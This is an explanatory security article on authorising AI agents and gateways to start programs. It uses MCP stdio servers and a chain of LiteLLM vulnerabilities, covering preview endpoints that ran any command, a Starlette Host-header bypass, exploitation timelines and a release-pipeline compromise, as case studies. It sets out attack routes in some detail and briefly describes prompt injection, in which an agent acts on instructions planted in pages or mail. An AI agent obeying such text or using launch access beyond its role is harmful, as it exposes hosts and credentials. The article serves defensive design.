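# Authorisation for AI agents that run programs: valid credentials, roles and least privilege

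## How AI agents and gateways come to run programs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out actions towards a goal. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it reads that text, picks out a request such as a weather lookup for New York, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request or its final answer. Developers call each of these requests a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so fetching a web page and deleting a database are both tool calls.

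Some tools let agents run commands directly. A less visible route matters as much, because separate programs provide many other tools and must be running before an agent can call them. Often a few lines in a configuration file start those programs, so anyone who can write those lines can choose what the computer runs. An organisation that deploys agents therefore has to decide who may write them, and whether holding a valid key is enough.

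### Tools, servers and gateways

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by MCP servers. Anthropic introduced it, and its use has grown fast. According to the July release post of Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, dating from November 2024 to February 2026.

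Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates one client for each server, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. A server offers tools and may run on the same machine as the host or remotely over the internet. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent.

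Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates a tool call over MCP with a weather lookup. The client sends a tools/list request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. One of the tools, get_weather, takes a city or zip code. When the model picks this tool, the client sends tools/call with the argument "New York", and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, though the specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

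An AI gateway is a server between applications and model providers that holds provider keys, applies limits and often connects to tools. A company with forty internal applications might run one so that each application uses a key issued by the gateway instead of its own provider key. The *MCP Overview* in the manual for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, gives a sample configuration with two tool servers at web addresses and a third that the gateway runs as a local program. agentgateway's *stdio Transport* documents the same arrangement for another gateway. Both gateways act as MCP clients and start programs on a shared machine for people elsewhere on the network.

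### One stdio connection, step by step

The stdio transport is the MCP connection in which the client starts the server as a local program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives a program. It begins with a configuration entry, typically of this form:

```json
"notes": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["/opt/notes/server.js", "/home/ana/notes"],
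  "env": { "NOTES_TOKEN": "..." }
}
```

The command names the program to start. The program receives the arguments, here a script and a folder, when it starts. The last line sets environment variables, which are named values that a program can read and that often contain secrets. Model Context Protocol's *Connect to local MCP servers* gives an example in which the command is npx, a utility that fetches a package from a public registry and runs it, with a flag that confirms the installation automatically. An entry like that fixes where the code comes from, but the code can change between launches unless the entry also pins a version.

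The client then starts the program. Cantina, a security firm, traced this step in the official MCP kits for Python and TypeScript. Both take the command, arguments and environment variables as plain values and pass them to the function that creates a new process (a running program). The TypeScript kit does so without a command shell, which prevents attacks that rely on how a shell interprets punctuation. This does little to stop someone who can write the entry, because the command field already accepts any program on the machine. MCP's maintainers wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes.

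Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), once the program is running, the client writes requests to its standard input, one per line, in a simple text format called JSON-RPC. The program writes its replies to standard output and can send log lines to a separate channel. Earlier versions of the protocol required a handshake first, but the version of 28 July 2026 dropped it, so a client may send a tool call as its first line. To stop the program, the client closes its input, waits for it to exit, and kills it if it does not. If the program crashes, the client should start it again.

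This order matters for security because the program is already running when the first message arrives. A command that names something other than an MCP server still runs, and the client detects the mistake only when it gets no proper reply. Approval of tool calls comes even later. Claude Desktop, the Anthropic application in the worked example, asks the user before each file operation, but it starts the file server when it launches, before the model has requested anything.

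An entry of this kind is executable configuration, a setting whose value determines what code a system will run. Launch permission is permission to make a host computer start a program, either directly or by changing a setting that will start one. Anyone who can edit the entry therefore has launch permission, even if no administrator meant to grant it.

### The privileges a started program receives

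A new program normally inherits the privileges of the process that started it. On Windows, the new process runs in the security context of its caller, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*. On Linux and macOS, it ordinarily keeps its parent's user identity. The file server in the Claude Desktop example therefore runs with all the permissions of the user's account, and the operating system would let it open any file that the user can. Its arguments list the folders it may open, but only the server's own code enforces that list.

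This is often tolerable on a laptop, where the person who edits the entry is usually the one whose privileges the program receives. On a gateway they are usually different people, and the program gets the gateway's account, which may be able to read the provider keys and every other user's tokens.

On Windows, a server can impersonate a user, temporarily taking on that user's identity so that the system applies the user's permissions. But Microsoft notes that if the server starts a program in the standard way during that time, the program gets the server's identity, although a developer could reasonably expect it to get the user's. The Software Engineering Institute warns in its secure coding standard that a child process with its parent's privileges extends the parent application's attack surface.

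Inheritance is the default, but operators can change it. They can run a program in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and system functions the program can reach. GitHub's MCP gateway, documented on pkg.go.dev, accepts a stdio server only if the server runs in a container, a common form of sandbox.

### Authentication and authorisation

Checking a hospital badge, however carefully, can confirm that its wearer is the night porter, but not whether the night porter may open the drugs cupboard.

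Authentication establishes who or what is calling, and authorisation decides whether that caller may perform a particular action. Software usually authenticates a caller by checking a credential, which is a secret or token, such as an API key, that the caller presents. Web servers return different status codes for the two failures. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server returns 401 for a missing or invalid token and 403 for a valid token that lacks the necessary permission.

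That MCP scheme is optional and covers only connections over HTTP. A stdio server instead takes its credentials from its environment, as with the token in the entry above. Such a token gives the server access to an outside service, but does not establish that anyone was authorised to start the server. MCP leaves that decision to the host application or the gateway.

### Two decision rules

In access control, the subject is the person or program that makes a request. The operation is the action requested, such as "edit", and the object is the thing acted on, such as "the list of tool servers". A permission is approval to perform an operation on an object. A role is a named job, such as developer or administrator, to which an organisation attaches permissions. In role-based access control (RBAC), which has its own formal model, a subject gets permissions by holding a role.

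Let k be a credential and let op stand for an operation together with its object. The credential-only rule is then:

allow(k, op) = valid(k)

The right-hand side does not contain op. Any genuine key permits every request that the rule governs, and this is the rule that in effect applied in LiteLLM when a flaw let any valid key start a program. The role-based rule adds a condition:

allow(k, op) = valid(k) and op ∈ permissions(role(owner(k)))

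Under the role-based rule, the key must be valid and its owner's role must permit the operation. Suppose Ana is a developer, Ben is an administrator, and only the administrator role includes adding a tool server. Both hold valid keys. Under the credential-only rule, both can add a server entry that names a command. Under the role-based rule, only Ben can, though both can still send prompts to a model. The policy enforcement point is the component that intercepts a request and allows or refuses it according to a policy.

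The difference is clearest when a token is stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a local proxy that starts stdio servers on request. An attacker who gets malicious code into the client's web page can steal the proxy's token and use it to make the proxy start any program the attacker names, with the user's privileges. Authentication still works as designed, because the token is genuine.

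The role-based rule depends on owner(k) being a single accountable party for each key, which is harder to ensure with agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who asked for a task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. If five agents share Ana's key, the rule treats all five as Ana.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

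The second rule alone does not make a system safe. If every role contains every permission, it leads to the same decisions as the first rule. Most of what else is needed is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Three of them apply directly to the second rule.

Least privilege determines how many permissions a role should include. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It adds that fewer programs need an audit after a misuse. Because the principle covers programs as well as people, it applies both to who may start a tool server and to what the server can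 reach while running.

The principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included access during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and were wary of systems that remember an earlier decision to save time. Stdio servers start at such moments, when an application opens or after a crash. Suppose a gateway checks Ben's role when he adds a server, and Ben later loses the role. Unless the gateway checks again or someone removes the entry, each restart launches his program based on the old decision.

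The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that a system refuses any request that nothing specifically permits, including requests nobody anticipated. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer forgets to list a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets someone in, and nobody may notice in normal use. When a gateway gains a feature for starting programs, the credential-only rule lets every existing key use it immediately, while the role-based rule lets no key use it until an administrator adds the permission to a role.

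Saltzer and Schroeder saw a breach of a principle as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. They did not present the principles as absolute.

### The confused deputy

Some failures get past a correct role check. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Any user could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system permitted the write because the compiler had its licence,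 and the billing information was lost.

The user was a legitimate customer who was allowed to run the compiler, so a role check before it ran would have passed him. In Hardy's analysis, the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. A gateway fits this description closely because it acts for its callers, it has its own account and secrets, and the programs it starts normally get its privileges.

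Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because his company had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the two authorities does not depend on the remedy.

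When the deputy is an agent, someone can mislead it without calling it. Prompt injection is text that someone places in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy, because the agent uses its user's authority to act on a web page or email that has none of its own. The agent's key is genuine and its role may well include the operation, in which case both decision rules allow the request. A narrow role still limits the harm. If the agent's role lacks launch permission, and the gateway checks every route to a launch, the agent cannot use its key to start a program, even if it follows the injected text.

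## The LiteLLM flaw that let any valid key start a program

In LiteLLM releases from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7, a developer such as Ana could start any program on the gateway's host with the same key she used to send prompts. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM's maintainers described it in a GitHub advisory, which a vulnerability database reprints as GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026).

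An endpoint is an address on a server that programs call for one operation. LiteLLM had one endpoint for saving a new MCP server and two for previewing a server before saving it, one to test the connection and one to list the server's tools. Both preview endpoints accepted a complete server configuration in the request, including the command, arguments and environment variables of a stdio server. LiteLLM then tried to connect to the server. Connecting to a stdio server means starting it, so the command ran on the gateway's host with the privileges of the gateway process.

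LiteLLM required the administrator role, PROXY_ADMIN, to save a server, but only a valid key to preview one. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, the default role for regular users is internal_user, which exists so that people can call models and manage their own keys. Those keys also worked on the preview endpoints, because LiteLLM did not apply its existing role-based access control there.

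### Why "test" is as powerful as "save"

Previewing a stdio server starts it, so the command has run even if the preview then reports a failed connection. For most other settings, it is fair to assume that a preview is harmless because it stores nothing.

Saving a server leaves an entry that Ben, the administrator, can find later. Previewing one leaves no such entry, which makes it more useful to an attacker. The preview endpoints were the easiest way to run a command "without persisting anything", as LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer put it (Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*). Ben therefore can't detect this kind of attack by reviewing the list of configured servers. He has to look for requests to the two endpoints and for unexpected programs that the gateway started.

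LiteLLM checked for administrator rights when a user changed stored data, but the danger was in launching a program. If it had instead required permission to make the host start a program, the check would have covered both buttons.

### Severity

The full record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), rates the flaw as high severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, at 8.7 out of 10 in version 4.0 and 8.8 in version 3.1. An attacker can reach the endpoints over a network, needs no help from another user, and can read data, alter it or shut the service down.

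The flaw is rated below critical because an attacker needs a low-privilege account. Under version 3.1 of the scoring system, the same ratings with no account required give 9.8, so needing a key lowers the score by one point. That reduction may be too large for a gateway, which is designed to hand out keys. A company with forty applications behind LiteLLM has at least forty places from which a key could leak, and a key from any of them would have been enough to exploit the flaw.

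### Two CVE numbers and one fix

Dholakia and Jaffer's post uses the number CVE-2026-30623 rather than CVE-2026-42271. The number comes from OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, published on 15 April 2026. The security firm had found the same weakness in more than a dozen AI products, each of which passed a user's command to an MCP kit that ran whatever it received. The advisory's entry for LiteLLM concerns the creation of MCP servers and does not mention previews. Dholakia and Jaffer describe a wider problem, in which an unchecked command could enter in three places: requests to create or update a server, the two preview endpoints, and servers that LiteLLM reloads from its configuration file or database.

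The accounts are consistent if we separate what the code did from who could make it do so. In all three places, LiteLLM started the command without checking it. But GitHub's advisory implies that only administrators could save a server, which would mean that on that route a gateway administrator could also run anything on the host. Some organisations intend administrators to have that power, while others would be alarmed by it. On the preview routes, anyone with a valid key could do the same, and nobody can have intended that. CVE-2026-42271 covers only the preview routes, but one set of code changes addressed both CVEs.

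The official entry for the other number, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), is a poor guide to the flaw. It appeared only on 15 July and names only version 1.18.10, which is far below the range in the other record. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added a score of 9.8 that assumes an attacker needs no account, but OX Security and LiteLLM both describe a flaw that requires one.

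A smaller disagreement, over two pre-release builds, could mislead anyone who relies on an automated scanner. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), an entry in a database that scanners can read, lists 1.83.6-nightly and 1.83.7.rc.1 as vulnerable. Dholakia and Jaffer list both as fixed and name the code change they contain. The database most likely applies "before 1.83.7" literally, which includes both builds. Version 1.83.7-stable has the fix according to both sources.

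### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM's developers made four changes. One was an allowlist of the only commands that a stdio entry may name: npx, uvx, python, python3, node, docker and deno. These are all common ways to launch an MCP server. An operator can extend the list through an environment variable on the gateway.

They then enforced the list at two points. LiteLLM now checks the command when it receives a request to create or update a server, and rejects the request if the command is not on the list. It checks again just before it starts the program, because the first check would miss a bad command saved in the database before the allowlist existed. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder asked for when they warned against relying on an earlier decision, although LiteLLM rechecks only the command and not the role of the person who saved it.

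The last change required the administrator role for both preview endpoints. After the upgrade, existing servers with unlisted commands no longer started, and ordinary users who had been testing servers for their teams began to get a 403 error. For anyone unable to upgrade, the GitHub advisory recommended blocking the two preview endpoints at a reverse proxy, a server that forwards requests to the gateway.

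### How a flaw in Starlette removed the need for a key

Dholakia and Jaffer told users that the problem "was not exploitable by unauthenticated users". That was true of the preview endpoints on their own, but a separate flaw (CVE-2026-48710) in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM is built on, meant it was no longer true of many running gateways.

Each web request has a path, which identifies the endpoint, and a Host header, which names the requested site. Starlette used the path to select which code to run. It also rebuilt the full web address from the Host header and the path, so that applications could read it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026), versions before 1.0.1 did not check that the Host header was well formed, so a malformed header could produce an address whose path differed from the request's actual path.

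LiteLLM's authentication code read the path from the rebuilt address. Some of the gateway's routes are public and need no key. LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* explains that an attacker could make the authentication code read the path of a public route while the framework ran a protected one. The code that validates keys had no bug, but LiteLLM treated the request as one that didn't need a key.

On 1 June, researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai combined the two flaws and ran commands on a LiteLLM host without credentials. They rated the combination 10.0 (*CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*). Starlette's flaw alone has a score of 6.5, which measures a mismatch between two strings in a library. SecWest's *BadHost* argues that this score badly understates the danger, and LiteLLM's case supports that argument. The bypass in LiteLLM has its own CVE number, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49468*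 lists its score as 9.5.

It is less clear how many gateways were open to the attack. The attacker must get a Host header of their choosing through to LiteLLM, and many reverse proxies and content delivery networks reject or rewrite malformed ones. The advisory that Docker Scout reprints states that most deployments are unaffected for this reason, but SecWest says that internal and research deployments often have no such proxy. Neither gives a count. LiteLLM also warns that a proxy that forwards the client's Host header unchanged may give no protection.

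### From disclosure to attacks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | The security firm X41 D-Sec finds the Starlette flaw while auditing vLLM, a program for serving models (SecWest) |
| 15 April | OX Security publishes its advisory |
| Probably by 22 April | LiteLLM releases 1.83.7-stable with the four changes |
| 25 April | LiteLLM's advisory on the preview endpoints appears on GitHub |
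| 8 May | The CVE-2026-42271 record becomes public |
| 21–22 May | Starlette 1.0.1 comes out, and X41 D-Sec discloses the flaw a day later |
| 1 June | Horizon3.ai confirms that the two flaws work together |
| 8 June | CISA lists CVE-2026-42271 as exploited and gives federal civilian agencies until 22 June to act |
| 26 August | Microsoft describes an attack on a LiteLLM gateway |
| 2 September | CISA lists the Starlette flaw, with a deadline of 16 September |

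The April release date is an inference. Obsidian Security dates a later version, 1.83.10-stable, to 22 April. Horizon3.ai dates the fix to 8 May, but that is the day the CVE record appeared, and Dholakia and Jaffer's list of patched versions ends with a nightly build of 1.83.10. Operators therefore probably had at least 47 days between the fix and CISA's listing.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, so the June entry is good evidence that attacks took place, but it does not describe how they worked. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported at the time that no details of the attacks were available and that nobody had confirmed whether the Starlette flaw was also being used. In its September entry, CISA notes only that the two flaws could be combined.

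Microsoft (2026) gives the fullest public account of an attack. Its investigators have high confidence that intruders probably got in through a LiteLLM gateway's exposed surface. They consider the evidence consistent with the two-flaw chain but do not say that they saw the chain in use.

The intruders' next steps are better documented. They read the gateway's environment variables and took provider keys, the gateway's master key and the connection string for its database. They used that string to copy the tables of model settings and gateway-issued keys. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and added their own login key to a service account so that they could return. Any program the gateway started could already reach almost everything they wanted. Upgrading does not invalidate stolen keys, so Microsoft advises operators to replace the credentials on any gateway that was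 exposed or compromised.

Attempts to exploit the flaw continued into the autumn. The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded 167 connections aimed at it on 7 November, according to GCVE. That figure counts only attempts against decoys, so it is little help in estimating how many real gateways attackers compromised.

### Which of the four changes would have stopped the attack

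In the first case, an attacker holds Ana's key and the gateway's authentication works. The preview endpoints require the administrator role, and Ana's role does not include launching programs, so the gateway refuses the attacker's direct request.

The allowlist alone would not have done so. It blocks an attacker who names some other program, but several of the permitted commands will run code that the caller supplies in the arguments. In a code comment quoted in STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026), LiteLLM's developers call this an "accepted residual risk" because the endpoints require an administrator. By their own reasoning, then, the allowlist depends on the role check. Checking the list both on input and at launch catches more entries, including old ones, but a permitted command passes both checks.

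The role check works only if ordinary users cannot make themselves administrators, and in April they still could. Obsidian Security found that a regular user could create a key with access to routes beyond their role, then use it to change the role on their own account. LiteLLM did not finish fixing this until 1.83.14-stable on 25 April. STAR Labs, a security firm preparing for a hacking contest, used a similar weakness against 1.83.7, which already had all four changes. Its researchers started with an ordinary user's key and ended up running code as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system.

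If the attacker has no key and relies on the Starlette flaw, whether a role check helps depends on where it is. Obsidian Security describes two layers in LiteLLM: a gate that decides whether a caller may reach an endpoint, and a check inside the endpoint on what the caller may do there. The malformed header gets a request past the gate, and would also get it past a role check placed in the gate. A role check inside the endpoint does not depend on the path. It requires an administrator, so it should refuse a caller with no identity.

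Version numbers suggest that this is what happened. Horizon3.ai's list of vulnerable releases ends at 1.83.6, but LiteLLM didn't close the Host-header bypass until 1.84.0, so something else in 1.83.7 seems to have broken the chain. Horizon3.ai mentions that 1.83.7 also updated LiteLLM's Starlette dependency, but the fixed version of Starlette did not exist until 21 May, after even the late date Horizon3.ai gives for 1.83.7. The allowlist is an unlikely cause for the reason already given. That leaves the role check, though this is inferred from release dates and has not been confirmed by a test.

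Even so, 1.83.7 was not enough for an exposed gateway. The bypass also opened other protected management routes, and LiteLLM tells affected operators to replace any keys created during the exposure and check for unexpected changes to users and settings. An intruder who used the bypass to create an administrator's key could return later and pass the role check, because the key would be valid. Operators needed 1.84.0, which also fixed an unrelated authentication bypass, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026).

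The allowlist would also have been of limited use here. Python is on the list, and the intruders in Microsoft's case ran at least one of their downloaders as Python code typed directly into a command. This shows only that the permitted tools were enough for their purposes, because Microsoft does not report what they sent to the preview endpoints, if they used them.

The reverse-proxy block from the GitHub advisory should have worked against both attackers. Starlette uses the real path to choose which code to run, so a proxy that refuses the two real preview paths stops the request regardless of its Host header or sender. The block also disabled the preview button for administrators until they upgraded.

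## Listing the requests and settings that can start a program

An operator who wants to restrict permission to launch programs needs a list of every request and stored setting that can lead to running code. In LiteLLM, blocking the two preview endpoints was not enough to protect a gateway, because ordinary users could also register Python code through the gateway's configuration, administrators could submit code as a content filter, and a restart could launch any commands stored in the database.

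### Working backwards from the code that runs

The easiest way to build the list is to start from the places in a gateway's source code where something new starts to run, and work back to the requests and settings that lead there. A gateway has a great many endpoints and settings but only a few of these places. At some of them the software creates a process, as the MCP kits do with a stdio command. At others it evaluates text as code or loads a module, which is a file of code that a program adds to itself while running.

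From each of those places, a reviewer traces back to every input that can reach it, such as a request field, an environment variable or a database row. If a command comes from storage, such as a database row, the reviewer also has to find out what writes it there, and keep tracing until they reach a person or program outside the gateway.

The search also has to cover third-party libraries. OX Security's researchers first saw the MCP problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that ran commands its users supplied. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they assumed the fault was in an adapter from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and only later traced it to MCP's own code. They had started from one product, whereas a reviewer who starts at the code that launches a program and works back finds every feature that uses it.

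The last step is to record who can change each input, based on the permissions the software enforces, which may differ from those in its manual. LiteLLM's ordinary users, for example, were only supposed to call models and manage their own keys.

The trace also gives a practical test for executable configuration. A setting counts, whatever its name or format, if changing it alone can change what code the host runs. A file name or web address can meet this test as easily as a field called "command". The PATH variable on Linux meets it because it determines which program the system starts when an entry contains only the name "python". If a setting names a file of code, the file counts too, so the people who can write to that file belong on the list with those who can edit the setting.

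### LiteLLM's routes to running code

Researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz made a search of this kind in LiteLLM's source code. As Shriki explains in *Off Guard* (2026), they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for features that accept a user's input and pass it to something that executes it. Their findings and LiteLLM's advisories together give at least these routes:

| What someone writes | What LiteLLM runs | Who could write it before the fixes |
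|---|---|---|
| A new or edited MCP server | The command in the entry | Administrators |
| An MCP server to preview | The command in the request | Anyone with a valid key |
| A server entry in the database or configuration file | The command in the entry, once LiteLLM reloads it | Anyone who can write to the database or file |
| A custom handler in the gateway's configuration | The Python code that the handler points to | Any authenticated user |
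| A custom guardrail | The Python code in the guardrail | Administrators, or anyone if the gateway had no master key |

The people who can write stored server entries are the hardest to identify. They include anyone who deploys the configuration file, restores a backup, or has the connection string for the database. The intruders in Microsoft's case stole that string and used it to copy tables. If such a string also permits writing, its holder could add a server entry and wait for LiteLLM to load it, without calling the endpoint that checks for an administrator. The launch-time check that Dholakia and Jaffer describe covers only the command.

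#### The configuration endpoint

Before version 1.83.0, LiteLLM let any authenticated user change the settings of the whole gateway, including its environment variables (CVE-2026-35029). GCVE's *GHSA-53MR-6C8Q-9789* (2026), a reprint of the GitHub advisory, lists what a user could do with this flaw. The most serious possibility involved pass-through endpoints, addresses at which the gateway forwards requests to another service. An operator can attach custom Python code to one, and a setting holds the code's location. A user who changed that setting to point at their own code could run it on the gateway.

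Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that LiteLLM could load a malicious module from cloud storage, so the code didn't have to be on the gateway's disk, as Palmer reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026). Even if a gateway loads a legitimate handler from a storage bucket, anyone who can overwrite that file can choose what the gateway runs, including when only administrators can edit the setting.

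The endpoint also accepted dangerous settings that don't run anything. One holds the location of the web interface's logo, so a user could change it to another file on the server and download that file as the logo. Two more hold the username and password for the web interface, so a user could overwrite them and take over a more privileged account. A password doesn't meet the test for executable configuration, but anyone who controls an administrator's password can log in and get launch permission, so an inventory without it would miss some of the users who can start a program.

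LiteLLM's developers fixed the endpoint by requiring the administrator role. For operators who could not upgrade, the advisory suggested only restricting who receives keys. Palmer gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version, but that number covers both this flaw and a second one that Check Point reported. The advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-35029 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, both give 1.83.0 for this flaw alone.

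#### Custom guardrails

A guardrail is a check that a gateway applies to prompts or answers, for example to block personal data. LiteLLM lets administrators write guardrails in Python, so running submitted code is part of the feature. Its endpoint for testing guardrails validated the code and ran it in a sandbox. Before version 1.82.0, the endpoints for creating and updating guardrails lacked those protections, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026).

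In the preview flaw, LiteLLM protected "save" for MCP servers but left "test" open. For guardrails, it protected "test" but left "save" open. A rule such as "always protect the test button" would have prevented only the first flaw. Tracing back from where the code runs leads to both buttons in each case.

Published scores for the guardrail flaw range from low to high severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-59821 Detail* (2026) lists GitHub's score of 2.1 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the scoring system. GitLab gives 4.7 under version 3.1, and *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives 7.2 under version 3. GitHub and GitLab both assume that the attacker already has high privileges and can do only limited damage. The second assumption is hard to accept because Wiz found that the flaw let an attacker run code as root. Changing the damage from low to high in GitLab's calculation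 gives 7.2, the same as INCIBE's score.

The assumption about privileges failed on some gateways as well. If an operator never set a master key, the credential that gives full control of LiteLLM, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator. The same formula gives 9.8 when no privileges are required and the damage is high. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. Anyone on the internet could submit a guardrail on those gateways. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* recommends that operators who cannot upgrade at once set a master key and limit the create and update endpoints to trusted administrators.

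#### An inventory goes out of date

LiteLLM's developers fixed the guardrail flaw in 1.82.0, the configuration endpoint in 1.83.0 and the preview endpoints in 1.83.7. A full inventory before 1.82.0 should have found all three.

The list would still have needed updating. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck listed two more LiteLLM flaws as exploited. One is another flaw in the handling of stdio configurations, and an attacker needs an account to use it. The other is in a template engine, a component that fills in text by evaluating expressions inside it. VulnCheck relies on public reports of attacks, and CISA had not listed either flaw. Still, template engines are easy to overlook in a search for places that run code, because people usually think of them as formatting tools.

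### Executable configuration outside the gateway

On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, through the project's own release system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key for an experimental agent platform run by LiteLLM's developers. The developers noticed the mistake but did not revoke the key, and in October the attacker used it to reach a GitHub token with the powers of the organisation's owner.

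From then on, the attacker ran code by editing configuration. A workflow file lists the commands that GitHub's automated build machines run for a project. The attacker added commits whose workflows collected the secrets available to those machines, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then changed the release system so that it took the package from a malicious repository.

This repository address, which looks like ordinary data, determined what code went into every copy of version 1.107.0. The malicious package was available on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images stayed up for almost another hour. None of these settings belongs to a running gateway, so tracing only the gateway's source code would have missed them. The systems that build and deploy a gateway need a separate inventory.

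### What the weakness labels hide

Vulnerability databases classify flaws by cause, using a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). LiteLLM's preview endpoints and its configuration endpoint had nearly the same flaw, a missing role check, and GitHub scored both at 8.7. But GitHub classed the preview flaw as command injection, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, and the configuration flaw as incorrect authorisation.

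Command injection usually means that an attacker inserts a command into a field meant for something else, such as a file name, by adding characters that the system treats as instructions. The standard remedy is to clean the input. On the preview endpoints, the field was supposed to contain a command, so the attacker could submit one directly. The official description of the flaw plainly mentions the missing role check, but a developer who went by the label "command injection" alone might filter the commands and leave the endpoint open to every key.

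The label "incorrect authorisation" identifies the missing check but not its consequence. The same label would fit a flaw that let one employee read another's invoices, so a security team that sorts its work by label could easily put CVE-2026-35029 behind less serious problems. After LiteLLM added a role check, an administrator could still run code on the host by editing a setting, although the label suggests that such a check is enough.

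GitHub gave the guardrail flaw yet another label, code injection, although the feature exists to accept code. Searching a database for one label would therefore find only some of LiteLLM's routes. An inventory is more useful if it records what each input can run and who can write that input, however the flaw is labelled.

### Letta, LangFlow and other products

LiteLLM is one of 17 products in OX Security's advisory, three of which the firm did not name. The products differed widely in who could supply the command to launch. LangBot required an account, Bisheng required one but let anyone register, and Langchain-Chatchat did not require one.

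The web interface of Letta, a platform for building agents with long-term memory, offered two ways to connect to an MCP server over the network but did not offer stdio. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how the researchers read Letta's source code and found that the server would accept a stdio connection anyway. They changed the connection type in a request from the interface's test button and ran commands on Letta's production servers. DocsGPT, another product in the advisory, had the same gap. Both have since fixed their hosted services. An inventory based on the interface would have missed this route, because a caller can write a request directly and use an option that the interface hides.

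LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, openly showed the stdio option and required a session token to use it, but it gave a token to anyone who asked, without a login. Under the credential-only rule, valid(k) was therefore true for everyone who could reach the server. OX Security found 915 LangFlow installations on Shodan, a search engine for devices on the public internet. The firm reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and got no direct acknowledgement until 18 March.

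An automatic login does little harm on a laptop that no one else can reach. But people often move tools like LangFlow to a server so that colleagues can use them, and the same default then gives launch permission to anyone who can connect. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that largely agrees with OX Security, accepts the argument that the 915 exposed copies are their operators' mistake because LangFlow's developers designed it for local use. That argument is only partly convincing, given how often such tools are moved to shared servers.

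In Langchain-Chatchat, a stranger could save a server entry whose command would run when the product's agent next became active. An innocent user might therefore trigger the launch. If a reviewer records only who can trigger a program, and not who can write its entry, the stranger will not appear in the inventory.

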